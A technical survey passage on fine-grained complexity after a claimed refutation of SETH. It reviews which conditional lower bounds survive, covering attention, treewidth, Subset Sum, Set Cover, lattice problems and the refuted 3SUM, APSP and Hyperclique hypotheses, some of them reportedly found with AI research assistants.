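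Josh Alman and Zhao Song found in 2023 that the size of the entries in the queries and keys also matters. They considered vectors with O(log n) coordinates, divided each inner product by the dimension d before exponentiating, and allowed an error of 1 over a polynomial in n. If all entries are of smaller order than √(log n), attention takes only n^(1+o(1)) time. If entries can reach a certain constant times √(log n), SETH implied that no truly subquadratic algorithm exists. For a million tokens, √(ln n) is about 3.7.

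The threshold is the point at which a single key can outweigh all the others. With entries up to B, the exponents are at most B². If B² is much smaller than log n, all the weights lie within a factor n^(o(1)) of each other. A low-degree polynomial then approximates the exponential well enough to replace the n × n table of weights with a product of two thin matrices. Once B² is a large enough multiple of log n, one weight can be as large as n others combined.

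The size of these entries is also why the bound needs low dimension. After the division by d, one extra shared coordinate changes the exponent by only about B²/d. If B² and d are both of order log n, that is a constant, so an orthogonal pair gets a weight only a constant factor larger than the rest, which is too little to stand out among n other keys. Alman and Song therefore started from approximate nearest neighbour, where good and bad pairs differ in a fixed fraction of the coordinates, so the exponents differ by a multiple of log n. Their bound therefore has the same restriction to vectors of dimension of order log N.

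Many later results also depend on SETH. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) lists extensions to training gradients, attention among triples of tokens and a common way of encoding positions. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) studies multi-layer transformers under SETH. In September 2026, a month before the refutation, *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) noted that essentially all earlier lower bounds for attention were conditional on SETH.

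Some of the bounds concern very short vectors. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) used a reduction from finding largest inner products, which was hard under SETH even in dimension 2^(Θ(log* n)). The function log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm to get from n down to 1, which is at most 5 for any n that could occur in practice. In the current form of this result, which Huang and Chen state under the OV hypothesis, attention needs nearly quadratic time in any dimension that tends to infinity, however slowly, as long as it stays below every fixed power of n. These vectors are shorter than the ones in OV because their entries are larger numbers, but the reductions still start from OV in dimension C log N.

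Huang and Chen simplified the last link to a single attention computation. They use the keys as values and multiply the queries by a factor β of order log n. The inner product of each output with its original query is then a weighted average of that query's inner products with the keys, and it is at most (ln n)/β below the largest. If the entries are integers, rounding gives the largest inner product exactly.

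Attention has become faster to compute when the number of coordinates, d, is fixed. The algorithm in the 2025 paper runs in time n^(2−1/d), up to logarithmic factors, and in November 2026 Huang and Chen lowered this to n^(2−2/(⌊d/2⌋+1)). The new exponent is 1 for d = 2 and 3, 4/3 for d = 4 and 5, and 3/2 for d = 6 and 7. For d = 64 it is about 1.94, compared with 1.98 before, though the hidden factors also grow with d. The exponent tends to 2 as d grows, so the result is consistent with the lower bound. The speedup comes from geometry and does not depend on the refutation of SETH.

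### Attention on changing data

In dynamic attention, the data change a little at a time, and the algorithm should update its output without starting again. *Algorithm and Hardness for Dynamic Attention Maintenance in Large Language Models* (van den Brand, Song and Zhou, 2024) gives an algorithm for a version in which each update changes one entry of the keys or values, and each query returns part of the current output. The algorithm processes updates in batches. For any τ between 0 and 1, it takes n^(ω(1,1,τ)−τ) time per update on average and n^(1+τ) per query, where n^(ω(1,1,τ)) is the time for multiplying an n × n matrix by an n × n^τ matrix. For small τ, ω(1,1,τ) is 2, so τ = 0.1 gives n^1.9 per update and n^1.1 per query.

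van den Brand and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve both times by a fixed power of n unless a hinted matrix-vector conjecture is false. This conjecture is independent of SETH. It comes from *Dynamic Matrix Inverse* (2019), which proposed three such conjectures as "a simple, believable, explanation" for why its algorithms were hard to improve. In the simplest case, an algorithm first receives two n × n matrices. A hint then selects n^τ columns of the first and n^τ rows of the second, and finally the algorithm must produce one column of the product of the selected parts. It can compute the whole product as soon as it has the hint, or wait and compute only the required column in n^(1+τ) steps. The conjecture says that no algorithm beats both options at once.

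Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted this in October 2026 for every τ below 0.1204, using the algorithm for thin matrix products that also refuted the hypotheses about 3SUM and shortest paths. *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (Majdoddin, 2026) extended the range to about 0.172. The lower bound for dynamic attention therefore no longer has a basis for small τ, where queries are fast and updates are slow. The refutation does not by itself provide a faster algorithm in that case.

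For larger τ the conjecture remains open. At τ ≈ 0.53, updates and queries each take about n^1.53 steps, and Majdoddin notes that the new method does not reach the conjectures at that point. At the upper end, τ = 1, faster matrix multiplication has lowered the time per update from about n^1.37 to n^1.25. This does not contradict the lower bound, which depends on the true exponent of matrix multiplication and falls with it.

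## What is left of the bounds for exponential-time and parameterized problems?

For polynomial-time problems such as comparing strings, measuring networks and computing attention, SETH limited how far the exponent on the input size could fall. For NP-hard problems, it supported bounds on the base of an exponential. It implied, for example, that no algorithm could improve a running time of 2^w to 1.99^w, where w measures how tangled the input is. Most of these bounds still have a basis, because their reductions work for clauses of any length. Subset Sum is the main exception, and its bound now depends on a conjecture about set covers.

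### Treewidth and the base of the exponent

Many NP-hard graph problems become easy on graphs that resemble a tree. A tree decomposition covers a graph with overlapping sets of vertices, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. Every edge must lie inside some bag, and the bags that contain a given vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width of any of its tree decompositions. Pathwidth is defined the same way, except that the bags must form a path, so it is never smaller than the treewidth.

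An independent set is a set of vertices no two of which are neighbours. To find a largest one, an algorithm works through the tree bag by bag. For each subset of the current bag, it records the size of the largest independent set that lies in the part of the graph covered so far and includes exactly those vertices of the bag. A bag has at most 2^(w+1) subsets, so the algorithm takes 2^w steps times a polynomial. Dominating Set takes about 3^w steps, because each vertex in a bag can be in one of three states: chosen, next to a chosen vertex, or not yet next to one.

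In 2011 Daniel Lokshtanov, Dániel Marx and Saket Saurabh proved that these bases are optimal under SETH. If SETH holds, no algorithm solves Independent Set in time (2−ε)^w times a polynomial, or Dominating Set in time (3−ε)^w times a polynomial, even if w is the pathwidth and the algorithm receives a decomposition with the input.

The reduction to Independent Set turns each variable of a CNF formula into a long path of vertices, grouped into consecutive pairs. A largest independent set of the path contains one vertex from each pair, where the first vertex stands for true and the second for false. The second vertex of each pair is adjacent to the first vertex of the next, so the value can change from true to false along the path but never back.

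Each clause needs a gadget that checks whether at least one of its literals is true. This can be a chain of triangles, one for each literal. The i-th triangle has corners a_i, b_i and c_i, and an edge joins b_i to a_(i+1). The chain also has two end vertices, one adjacent to a_1 and the other to the last b. Suppose an independent set contains both end vertices and one corner of every triangle. If it contained none of the c corners, it would have to contain b_1, then b_2, and so on up to the last b, but that b is adjacent to an end vertex. It must therefore contain some c_i. An edge joins c_i to the path vertex that would make the i-th literal false, so the independent set can reach its full size only if some literal in the clause is true.

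Because a value can change once along its path, the construction repeats the whole list of clauses n + 1 times. The n paths have at most n changes in total, so at least one repetition contains no change, and the values there satisfy every clause.

For a formula with 40 variables and 200 clauses of three literals, the graph has about 746,000 vertices. But a path decomposition can move along all the paths together, keeping roughly one vertex of each in the bag, so the pathwidth is only slightly more than 40. An algorithm for Independent Set running in time 1.9^w would therefore decide satisfiability in time 1.9^n, up to a polynomial factor. Longer clauses only lengthen the chains of triangles, so the CNF-SAT hypothesis is enough for this bound.

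### Why a faster SAT algorithm does not lower the base

Applying the 2026 algorithms to Independent Set would require at least one variable per vertex. On the graph with 746,000 vertices, their running time of 2 to the power of N/√(log N) is about 2^169,000 steps, even without the hidden constant. Working through the bags takes a little over 2^40 steps per bag. The new algorithms are faster on an N-vertex graph only if its width is at least of order N log log N/√(log N), which is nearly proportional to N. The lower bounds would be false only if some algorithm also beat the base on long, thin graphs.

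In *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth*, Greilhuber, Marx and colleagues (November 2026) confirmed that many of the treewidth bounds still hold under the CNF-SAT hypothesis, which they call CNF-SETH. They also proved a new bound of this kind for a large class of problems. In these problems, each variable takes one of a fixed set of values, each constraint assigns a cost to the values of a few variables, and the aim is to minimize the total cost. An instance can also rule out any chosen values for any variable.

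The optimal base for such a problem is the size of the largest set of values on which the constraints can express that two variables differ. If that set has 100 values, the problem is at least as hard as colouring a graph with 100 colours, and no algorithm takes time (100−ε)^w. If it has only three of the 100 values, an algorithm by Greilhuber and colleagues takes time 3^w.

### The Primal Pathwidth SETH

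The lower bound of Greilhuber and colleagues holds under an even weaker assumption than the CNF-SAT hypothesis. Michael Lampis proposed this assumption, the Primal Pathwidth SETH (pw-SETH), in *The Primal Pathwidth SETH*. The primal graph of a formula has a vertex for each variable and an edge between any two variables that share a clause. The pw-SETH is the claim that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time (2−ε)^pw·n^(O(1)), where n is the number of variables and pw is the width of a path decomposition of the primal graph, given with the input.

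The hypothesis is stated for clauses of width 3, but it is equivalent to the same statement for clauses of any width. Splitting long clauses in the usual way adds many new variables, which ruins a bound in terms of n, but it increases the pathwidth by at most 2. The variables of a clause are all adjacent to one another in the primal graph, so some bag contains all of them. One can replace that bag with a series of copies, adding one or two of the new variables to each.

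The CNF-SAT hypothesis implies pw-SETH, because the pathwidth of a formula is always smaller than its number of variables. The converse is unknown. Of the two, pw-SETH is the safer assumption, because it could be true even if CNF-SAT had a 1.5^n-time algorithm.

Yoichi Iwata and Yuichi Yoshida proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about nondeterministic machines with k bits of memory, plus a few more to keep track of their position. The claim is that no algorithm can decide in time (2−ε)^k, up to a polynomial factor, whether such a machine accepts its input. The machine may run for much longer than k steps, and a formula describing the run needs variables for every step. The formula's pathwidth corresponds to the machine's memory, and its number of variables to the running time.

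Lampis proved that pw-SETH is equivalent to each of the following lower bounds, where ε can be any positive constant and the first five times allow an additional polynomial factor:

| Problem | Excluded running time |
|---|---|
| Independent Set | (2−ε)^pw |
| Dominating Set | (3−ε)^pw |
| Colouring with k colours, for fixed k ≥ 3 | (k−ε)^pw |
| Colouring with any number of colours | pw^((1−ε)pw) |
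| Deleting the fewest vertices that destroy all cycles of length 4 | (√2−ε)^(pw²) |
| Colouring where each vertex has its own list of allowed colours | n^((1−ε)pw), for large pw |

An algorithm for Dominating Set with running time 2.99^pw would therefore lead to better algorithms for every problem in the table. Before Lampis's work, researchers knew only that such an algorithm would refute SETH. Since SETH is now false, that implication is no longer a reason to doubt that the algorithm exists, but the equivalences still hold.

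pw-SETH even restores a bound that is weaker under the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). ETH had excluded colouring algorithms with running time pw^(o(pw)), and Brunner and colleagues recover only the exclusion of 2^(O(pw^(1−ε))), which does not distinguish 2^pw from pw^pw. Under pw-SETH the exponent of the pw^pw algorithm is exactly right.

There are fewer equivalences for treewidth. The fastest Dominating Set algorithm on tree decompositions uses fast subset convolution, which relies on counting, so a faster satisfiability algorithm might not speed it up. The lower bound still applies, because every path decomposition is also a tree decomposition.

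### Support from sums

The treewidth version of pw-SETH, called tw-SETH, has further support that does not come from satisfiability. In *k-SUM Hardness Implies Treewidth-SETH*, Lampis (2025) derived it from the hardness of k-SUM, the problem of choosing one number from each of k lists of n numbers so that the chosen numbers add up to zero.

A formula can describe the search for a solution by storing the running total after each choice. Hashing can shrink the numbers to about n^k without creating false solutions, so the total takes about k log n bits. But the best k-SUM algorithms take only about n^(k/2) steps, so a faster satisfiability algorithm would improve on them only if the formula's treewidth were about (k/2) log n. Lampis therefore shrinks the numbers to about n^(k/2), which creates some false solutions. The formula then describes a game in which one player proposes a solution and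 the other asks a follow-up question that exposes it if it is false. A tree decomposition can branch to cover the possible questions but a path decomposition cannot, so the argument yields tw-SETH but not pw-SETH.

Since then, Anthropic has refuted the 3SUM hypothesis with an algorithm that Alman and Vassilevska Williams reported. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) extended the refutation to the k-SUM hypothesis for every odd k. The new algorithms improve the standard exponent for odd k, (k+1)/2, by a small amount that depends on k, so the exponent for k = 5 is now just below 3. If tw-SETH were false, k-SUM would have algorithms with exponent (1−ε)k/2 for one fixed ε and all large k, and none of the new algorithms comes close to this. A note added to Lampis's paper concludes that the 3SUM result does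 not seem to affect the paper's argument much.

The treewidth bounds have better support than most of what SETH once implied. The CNF-SAT hypothesis implies them. For problems such as Independent Set and Max Cut, the hardness of k-SUM implies them too. The Set Cover Conjecture also implies them, by way of Subset Sum.

### Subset Sum

Richard Bellman's textbook algorithm solves Subset Sum with n numbers and a target T in about nT steps. It records which totals up to T can be made from the first number, then from the first two, and so on. With 100 numbers and a target of a million, this takes about 100 million steps, whereas there are 2^100 subsets.

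Amir Abboud, Karl Bringmann, Danny Hermelin and Dvir Shabtay proved that, under SETH, no algorithm solves Subset Sum with target T in time T^(1−ε)·2^(o(n)) for any ε > 0. Their reduction starts from k-SAT, which can now be solved in subexponential time for every fixed k, so it no longer supports the bound.

Replacing SETH with the CNF-SAT hypothesis is harder for Subset Sum than for edit distance. The textbook reduction from SAT to Subset Sum gives every clause its own digit in the target T. For a formula with n variables and n² clauses, T would exceed 2^(n²), and an algorithm taking T^0.99 steps would be far slower than trying all 2^n assignments. A tight bound requires a target close to 2^n, which leaves less than one bit per clause on average when there are more clauses than variables.

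Jin and Mao (2026), in *Subset Sum in Almost-Linear Time*, had an unlucky date. Their paper of October 16 gives an algorithm with running time n + Δ^(1+o(1)), where Δ is the largest of the numbers, and calls its dependence on Δ almost optimal under SETH. On the same day, Anthropic's model found the core of its refutation. (Chen, Mao and Zhang had posted the same running time four days earlier.)

The algorithm exploits a regularity in the attainable sums. If the numbers are random, nearly every sum in the middle of the range is attainable, so only sums near the two ends require work. Other inputs may leave gaps throughout the range, but one can represent nearly all the numbers as points in a space of a few dimensions. The sums again fill the interior of that space, so the algorithm only has to examine a thin shell around it.

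The claim of optimality still holds if the Set Cover Conjecture is true. Marek Cygan and colleagues showed in 2016 that the conjecture excludes algorithms for Subset Sum with running time T^(1−ε)·n^(O(1)). This also excludes time n + Δ^0.99, since Δ is at most T once numbers larger than T are discarded. Their bound does not exclude algorithms with a larger factor in n, such as T^0.99·2^(√n), which the SETH bound did exclude.

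### The Set Cover Conjecture

The Set Cover Conjecture concerns the problem of covering n elements with as few of the given sets as possible. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that, when every set has at most k elements, no algorithm solves the problem in time (2−ε)^n, up to a factor polynomial in the input size. It implies the bound for Subset Sum, and also that the best known algorithms for Steiner Tree and Connected Vertex Cover are essentially optimal. Both problems ask for a smallest connected part of a graph, which must contain certain points in Steiner Tree and touch every edge in Connected Vertex Cover.

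Lampis used the conjecture as evidence for pw-SETH. A formula can represent a Subset Sum instance by storing the running total after each number, using log₂ T bits for each total. Each total depends only on the previous one, so the pathwidth is about log₂ T. A SAT algorithm running in time (2−ε)^pw would therefore solve Subset Sum in time T^(1−δ) for some δ > 0.

Nobody has derived the Set Cover Conjecture from SETH or SETH from the conjecture, so the refutation of SETH does not directly bear on the conjecture. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* still assumed it in November 2026. But the evidence for it closely resembles the old evidence for SETH, as Alman, Li and Pratt (2026) pointed out in *An algorithm for k-set cover* in August, two months before the refutation. For both k-SAT and k-set cover, the best algorithms saved on the order of n/k in the exponent, and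 improvements changed only the constant factor in that saving.

For sets of at most 1,000 elements, Mikko Koivisto's 2009 algorithm has an exponent of 0.9995n. A 2010 method by Andreas Björklund lowers it to about 0.99907n, and the algorithm of Alman and colleagues lowers it to about 0.99904n. Alman and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can save even 1.00001n/k from an exponent of n when the maximum set size k is large. The corresponding question for k-SAT has now been answered, with a saving that does not shrink as k grows.

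Nederlof (2026), in *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"*, describes an algorithm that runs in (2−ε)^n time on inputs whose solution consists of at least σn sets, where σ is any positive constant and ε depends on σ. Hard inputs must therefore have solutions with relatively few, large sets. This is consistent with the conjecture, in which k grows as ε shrinks.

Volker Strassen's asymptotic rank conjecture, from algebra, is a more serious threat to the Set Cover Conjecture. It generalizes the popular conjecture that multiplying two n × n matrices takes only n^(2+o(1)) steps. If Strassen's conjecture is true, Set Cover on n elements with sets of any bounded size can be solved in time 1.89^n, and the Set Cover Conjecture is false. Nobody has proved either conjecture. The best known bound on the matrix multiplication exponent fell to 2.25 in October. This is compatible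 with both conjectures, but anyone who takes it as a sign that the exponent will reach 2 has some reason to be wary of the Set Cover Conjecture.

### Why other NP-complete problems did not speed up

Fortnow remarked on the blog Computational Complexity that the refutation gives nothing new for Subset Sum or the Travelling Salesman problem, and a count of variables supports this. A translation into 3-SAT is useful only if it has fewer than about n√(log n) variables.

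Specifying a tour in the Travelling Salesman problem with n cities takes log₂(n!) bits, which is about n log n. For 1,000 cities this is about 8,530 variables, not counting those needed to check the tour's length. Even if the hidden constant is 1 and the log log factor is ignored, the new algorithms would take about 2^2360 steps. The classical algorithm of Held and Karp, which builds up the best route through each subset of the cities, takes about 2^1000.

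A SAT formula for Subset Sum needs only n variables to specify a subset, but it must also add up the chosen numbers. If the numbers have b bits, the addition takes on the order of nb gates, each with its own variable. Bellman's algorithm already solves inputs with short numbers in about n²·2^b steps, so the hard inputs have numbers of at least about n/2 bits, and their formulas have on the order of n² variables. For 100 numbers of 100 bits, the formula needs about 10,000 single-bit additions, each with several gates. Splitting the list in half and tabulating the sums of each half solves the problem in about 2^50 steps, and no current SAT bound comes near that for so large a formula.

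Set Cover exceeds the limit for much the same reason as the Travelling Salesman problem. A cover may consist of n/k sets, chosen from as many as n^k. Specifying each set takes k log n bits, so specifying the whole cover takes about n log n bits.

Faster algorithms for Subset Sum did appear in October 2026. The best running time had been 2^(n/2) since 1974, apart from polynomial-factor savings. A paper by OpenAI dated October 4 lowered it to 2^(0.49n). Li and Ye (2026), in *Subset Sum via Partial Match*, independently reached 2^((1/2 − 1/450000)n) with a different method, which saves a factor of 2 for every 450,000 numbers. Fortnow's figure of roughly 2^(n/2) was therefore slightly out of date, but the explanation is still right, because neither result came from a translation into SAT.

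Li and Ye write the solution, a string of zeros and ones, as the sum of two strings. The first has entries 0 and 1, and the second may also contain −1. A 0 in the solution can come from 0 + 0 or 1 + (−1), and a 1 from 0 + 1 or 1 + 0, so a solution of length m has 2^m such representations. Because the algorithm needs to find only one of them, it can keep just the strings whose sums leave certain remainders modulo a random prime, which makes both lists much shorter.

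Some of the remaining pairs add up to strings containing a 2 or a −1, and the algorithm must reject these. In a valid pair, a 1 in the second string lies opposite a 0 in the first, a −1 opposite a 1, and a 0 opposite either. Testing the pairs therefore means matching strings against patterns in which the 0s are wildcards. Li and Ye showed that any method that beats filling in the wildcards by exhaustive search by a fixed factor in the exponent gives a Subset Sum algorithm faster than 2^(n/2).

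### The Closest Vector Problem

A lattice is the set of all integer linear combinations of given basis vectors. The Closest Vector Problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target. The answer depends on how one measures distance. The ℓ_p norm of a vector x is the p-th root of the sum of |x_j|^p over its coordinates, so p = 2 gives Euclidean distance and p = 1 adds up the absolute values.

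In 2017, Huck Bennett, Alexander Golovnev and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz began a line of work that derived lower bounds for this problem from SETH. According to *How to Round Spiky Balls into Submission* (Aggarwal and Morolia, 2026), this work showed that, under SETH, solving the problem exactly takes at least 2^((1−ε)n) time for every ε > 0 and every finite p that is not an even integer. The result does not cover the Euclidean norm (p = 2), on which cryptography relies.

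The reduction has one basis vector for each variable, and the vector's coefficient, 0 or 1, is the variable's truth value. Extra coordinates make the distance too large if any coefficient is not 0 or 1. Each clause adds coordinates that should contribute the same amount to the distance whenever the clause is true, and more when it is false.

For p = 1, two coordinates per clause are enough. If s of the k literals in a clause are true, the two coordinates can contribute |s − 1| + |s − k|, which is k − 1 for every s from 1 to k and k + 1 for s = 0. This works for clauses of any length, so the CNF-SAT hypothesis can replace SETH for p = 1.

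For p = 2, one coordinate is enough for a clause with two literals, because (s − 3/2)², where s is the number of true literals, is 1/4 if s is 1 or 2 and 9/4 if s is 0. But no set of coordinates works for three literals, because a sum of squares is a polynomial of degree 2 in the truth values, and a function that singles out one of the eight combinations of three values has degree 3. In general, for even p, no set of coordinates works for clauses with more than p literals, and a reduction based on SETH must handle arbitrarily long clauses.

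The coordinate for two literals still gives a weaker lower bound for the closest vector problem in the Euclidean norm. It reduces Max-2-SAT to this problem, and 3-SAT reduces to Max-2-SAT with only a constant-factor increase in size. ETH therefore excluded 2^(o(n))-time algorithms for the Euclidean problem. Under SH, the same reduction excludes running times of 2^(O(n^(1−ε))). The best known algorithm takes 2^(n+o(n)) steps.

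In November, Aggarwal and Morolia gave the first exact 2^(O(n))-time algorithm for the ℓ_p problem for any p strictly between 1 and 2, by treating it as a random mixture of Euclidean problems. No such algorithm is known for p = 1, so the lower bound there is still well below the best known running time.

### What this means for cryptography

The refutation of SETH is not an attack on lattice-based encryption, which is now a standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and depends for its security on the difficulty of Euclidean lattice problems. An attacker would need to translate a lattice problem into SAT, and the translation is too large. Enumeration, the standard way to list candidates for the closest vector, goes through up to about n^(n/2) candidates, so specifying one takes on the order of n log n bits. Computing its distance to the target also takes on the order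 of n² multiplications.

SETH did not determine key sizes either. Aggarwal and Morolia note that the running times of the best algorithms determine the parameters. The refutation has not changed those times. The conditional lower bounds would have been a poor guide anyway, because they concern exact solutions to worst-case inputs, whereas an attacker usually faces random inputs and can often use an approximate solution.

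Before ETH was refuted, cryptographers had a general reason to doubt that the exact Euclidean problem had a 2^(o(n)) algorithm, because one would have contradicted a hypothesis that most experts believed. SH does not rule out an algorithm that takes time 2^(n/log n), which in dimension 1,000 is about 2^100 instead of 2^1000. No such algorithm is known, and the SAT algorithms do not suggest one. But for decades no known k-SAT algorithm saved more than a fixed factor in the exponent either, which is a reason to leave generous safety margins when choosing parameters that must last.

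## Can the other hypotheses of fine-grained complexity take SETH's place?

Weaker hypotheses about satisfiability now support most of the bounds that SETH once gave. Fine-grained complexity also had hypotheses that do not involve satisfiability. If one of them implied the same bounds, it could replace SETH, and no new SAT algorithm would threaten it. But the two best known were refuted about three weeks before SETH, and the most promising replacement was refuted in November.

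### 3SUM and shortest paths

Besides SETH, the field's main assumptions concerned three problems:

- 3SUM: given n integers, decide whether three of them add up to 0. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps.
- All-Pairs Shortest Paths (APSP): given a network of n points with lengths on its edges, find the distance between every two points. The textbook algorithm takes about n³ steps.
- Exact Triangle: given a graph on n vertices with integer weights on its edges, decide whether the weights of some triangle add up to 0. Trying every triangle takes about n³ steps.

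The hypotheses were that no algorithm lowers any of these exponents by a fixed amount. The Exact Triangle hypothesis was the safest, because a truly subcubic algorithm for that problem would also give faster algorithms for the other two problems.

In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted all three hypotheses with algorithms that take n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM, n^2.9995 for APSP and n^2.9983 for Exact Triangle. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research version of Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that assume weighted cliques are hard to find. After 16 million tokens without human input, Claude found the central algorithm, which undermines that assumption.

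The method turns Exact Triangle into a question about matrices. Suppose that every triangle has one corner in each of three groups A, B and C of n vertices. The algorithm chooses a prime p, reduces the weights modulo p, and handles together all pairs (a, b) whose weight leaves the same remainder r. It replaces each c in C with p copies, labelled 0 to p − 1. It joins a to the copy labelled w(a,c) + r and b to the copy labelled −w(b,c), both modulo p, where w(a,c) is the weight of the edge between a and c. The two labels are equal exactly when the three weights add up to a multiple of p.

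For example, let p = 5 and let the weights be 7 between a and b, 4 between a and c, and −11 between b and c. Then r = 2, and a gets an edge to the copy labelled 6 − 5 = 1. b gets an edge to the copy labelled 11 − 10 = 1, so a and b have a common neighbour. For every pair with a common neighbour, the algorithm checks whether the weights really add up to 0.

Splitting the vertices of C into small batches gives about n separate tasks. Each task is to decide, for about n²/√D of the n² pairs, whether the pair has a common neighbour among D copies, where D is a small power of n. This means computing about n²/√D chosen entries of the product of an n × D matrix and a D × n matrix. Computing the whole product takes a little over n² steps per task, which gives n³ in total and saves nothing. Computing the chosen entries one at a time is even slower.

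The saving comes from an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Multiplying every entry of one vector of length 3 by every entry of another takes nine multiplications, and the inner product of two other vectors of length 4 takes four more. Schönhage's identity gives all these results, apart from harmless error terms, with ten multiplications instead of 13. Applying it recursively L times gives a tree with 10^L multiplications at its leaves, which together yield many thin matrix products.

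A single entry of such a product uses about D^1.66 multiplications, more than the D of the direct method, but only one of them is used for that entry alone. Alman and Vassilevska Williams skip every branch of the tree that isn't used for any wanted entry. They prove that computing n²/√D wanted entries together takes only about n²/D^(1/18) multiplications, and a refined version improves the exponent from 1/18 to 0.063.

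The savings are tiny because D can be at most n^(1/18) in this construction, and checking the false matches uses up half the gain. The exponent for Exact Triangle therefore falls by 0.063/36, or 0.00175, and the older reductions from 3SUM and APSP preserve only a half and a third of that, respectively. Majdoddin's *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions* has since removed these losses. By October 11 the record for 3SUM on Big O Speedrun had fallen to n^1.962. Karingula and Lovett have also published *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026).

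Dozens of other problems have known reductions to one of the three, and all of these now have faster algorithms. They include:

- tree edit distance, which biologists use to compare folded RNA molecules and which now takes n^2.9995 steps instead of about n³
- APSP in directed graphs whose edges all have length 1, where the only gains since an algorithm by Uri Zwick in 2002 had come from faster matrix multiplication
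- the knapsack problem with n items and capacity t, which now takes about n + t^(2−δ) steps for some δ above 0
- finding k mutually adjacent vertices whose edge weights add up to 0, or to the smallest or largest possible total, which now takes n^(k−0.0017k/3) steps when k is divisible by 3

The last of these refutes the weighted k-clique hypotheses. The proof divides the clique's k vertices into three groups and treats every possible group as a single vertex in an Exact Triangle problem.

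Problems that are only known to be at least as hard as 3SUM or APSP did not get faster algorithms. For example, 3SUM reduces to the problem of deciding whether three of n points in the plane lie on a line. No truly subquadratic algorithm for that problem is known, but the reason for not expecting one no longer holds.

### The Hyperclique Hypothesis

The weighted k-clique hypotheses and the Hyperclique Hypothesis had both supported the Orthogonal Vectors (OV) hypothesis in moderate dimension. Andrea Lincoln, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams proposed the Hyperclique Hypothesis in 2018. They conjectured that for k > h ≥ 3 and any ε > 0, no algorithm finds a k-clique in an h-uniform hypergraph on n vertices in O(n^(k−ε)) time. They excluded ordinary graphs (h = 2) because fast matrix multiplication is faster than exhaustive search there.

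Fischer refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes n^((1−ε_h)k) steps. The algorithm came out of a long conversation with ChatGPT, and Claude then refined it, both with little human input.

Two earlier theorems had suggested that algebra could not help. To count the 4-cliques in a 3-uniform hypergraph, one adds up the product

A(x,y,z) · B(x,y,w) · C(x,z,w) · D(y,z,w)

over all choices of four vertices x, y, z and w. Each factor is 1 if its three vertices form a hyperedge and 0 otherwise. Fast matrix multiplication works by multiplying cleverly chosen combinations of the inputs, but Lincoln and colleagues had shown that for this sum the same approach needs n⁴ products. Per Austrin, Petteri Kaski and Kaie Kubjas had shown that an algorithm also needs on the order of n⁴ steps if it always combines the factors in the same order, for example A with B, C with D, and then the two results.

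Fischer's algorithm uses different orders for different parts of the sum. It creates parts that favour different orders by using an identity about two square tables of numbers, U and V. The direct total is the sum of each entry of U times the entry of V in the same position. The mirrored total uses the mirror-image entry of V instead. The direct total equals the mirrored total plus a correction, which is the sum of (U_ij − U_ji)(V_ij − V_ji) over all i < j. If U has rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, and V has rows 5, 6 and 7, 8, the direct total is 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70. The mirrored total is 5 + 14 + 18 + 32 = 69, and the correction is (2 − 3)(6 − 7) = 1.

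The entries of the algorithm's tables are themselves matrices. The mirrored terms combine into larger matrices that are faster to handle when B is paired with C and D with A, while the corrections grow in a way that makes it faster to pair A with B and C with D. After many rounds the algorithm has a mixture of pieces, and it evaluates each one in whichever order is faster. Anthropic's refutation of ETH also writes a count as a signed sum and chooses an order for each term, and its appendix contains the same identity for 2 × 2 tables.

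Fischer's proof gives an algorithm that finds 4-cliques in 3-uniform hypergraphs in n^3.99999 steps, or about n^3.958 with the best current matrix multiplication. It also gives an algorithm that finds k equally spaced numbers in a set of integers up to N in N^(2−ε) steps, where ε depends on k, which refutes another recent hypothesis. Many lower bounds lost their basis, including some for detecting induced 4-cycles and for computing the volume covered by a set of boxes. Some bounds in database theory survive because they need only a weaker hypothesis, which rules out algorithms that take nearly linear time in the number of hyperedges.

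The saving ε_h in the proof shrinks doubly exponentially as h grows, so the version of the hypothesis that says no single saving works for every h remains open. This version would still support OV, and it is the best candidate outside satisfiability for replacing SETH. But the evidence for it is thin, because Fischer did not try to optimize how ε_h depends on h.

### What is left of the argument from nondeterminism?

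In 2016, while people still believed SETH and the hypotheses about 3SUM and APSP, Marco Carmosino and colleagues argued that no deterministic reduction could show that SETH implied the other two. They relied on Nondeterministic SETH (NSETH), the hypothesis that unsatisfiable formulas have no proofs that can be checked substantially faster than trying every assignment.

3SUM does have short proofs of a negative answer. A proof that no three of n numbers add up to 0 consists of a prime p of about n^1.5 and a list of every triple whose sum is a multiple of p. If p is well chosen, the list has only about n^1.5 triples. A checker can count such triples independently in about n^1.5 steps with the fast Fourier transform, then confirm that the list is complete and that none of the sums is actually 0. Carmosino and colleagues also found proofs for APSP and Exact Triangle that can be checked in about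 n^2.63 steps with current matrix multiplication.

If NSETH was true, there was no deterministic fine-grained reduction from CNF-SAT to 3SUM. With such a reduction, one could prove a formula unsatisfiable by running the reduction and supplying a short proof for every answer about 3SUM. A checker could verify this in 2^((1−δ)n) steps for some δ above 0, which would contradict NSETH.

This argument no longer holds for k-SAT. NSETH is false for k-SAT, and the conclusion is trivially false too, because a reduction from k-SAT to 3SUM can now solve the formula in subexponential time without using 3SUM.

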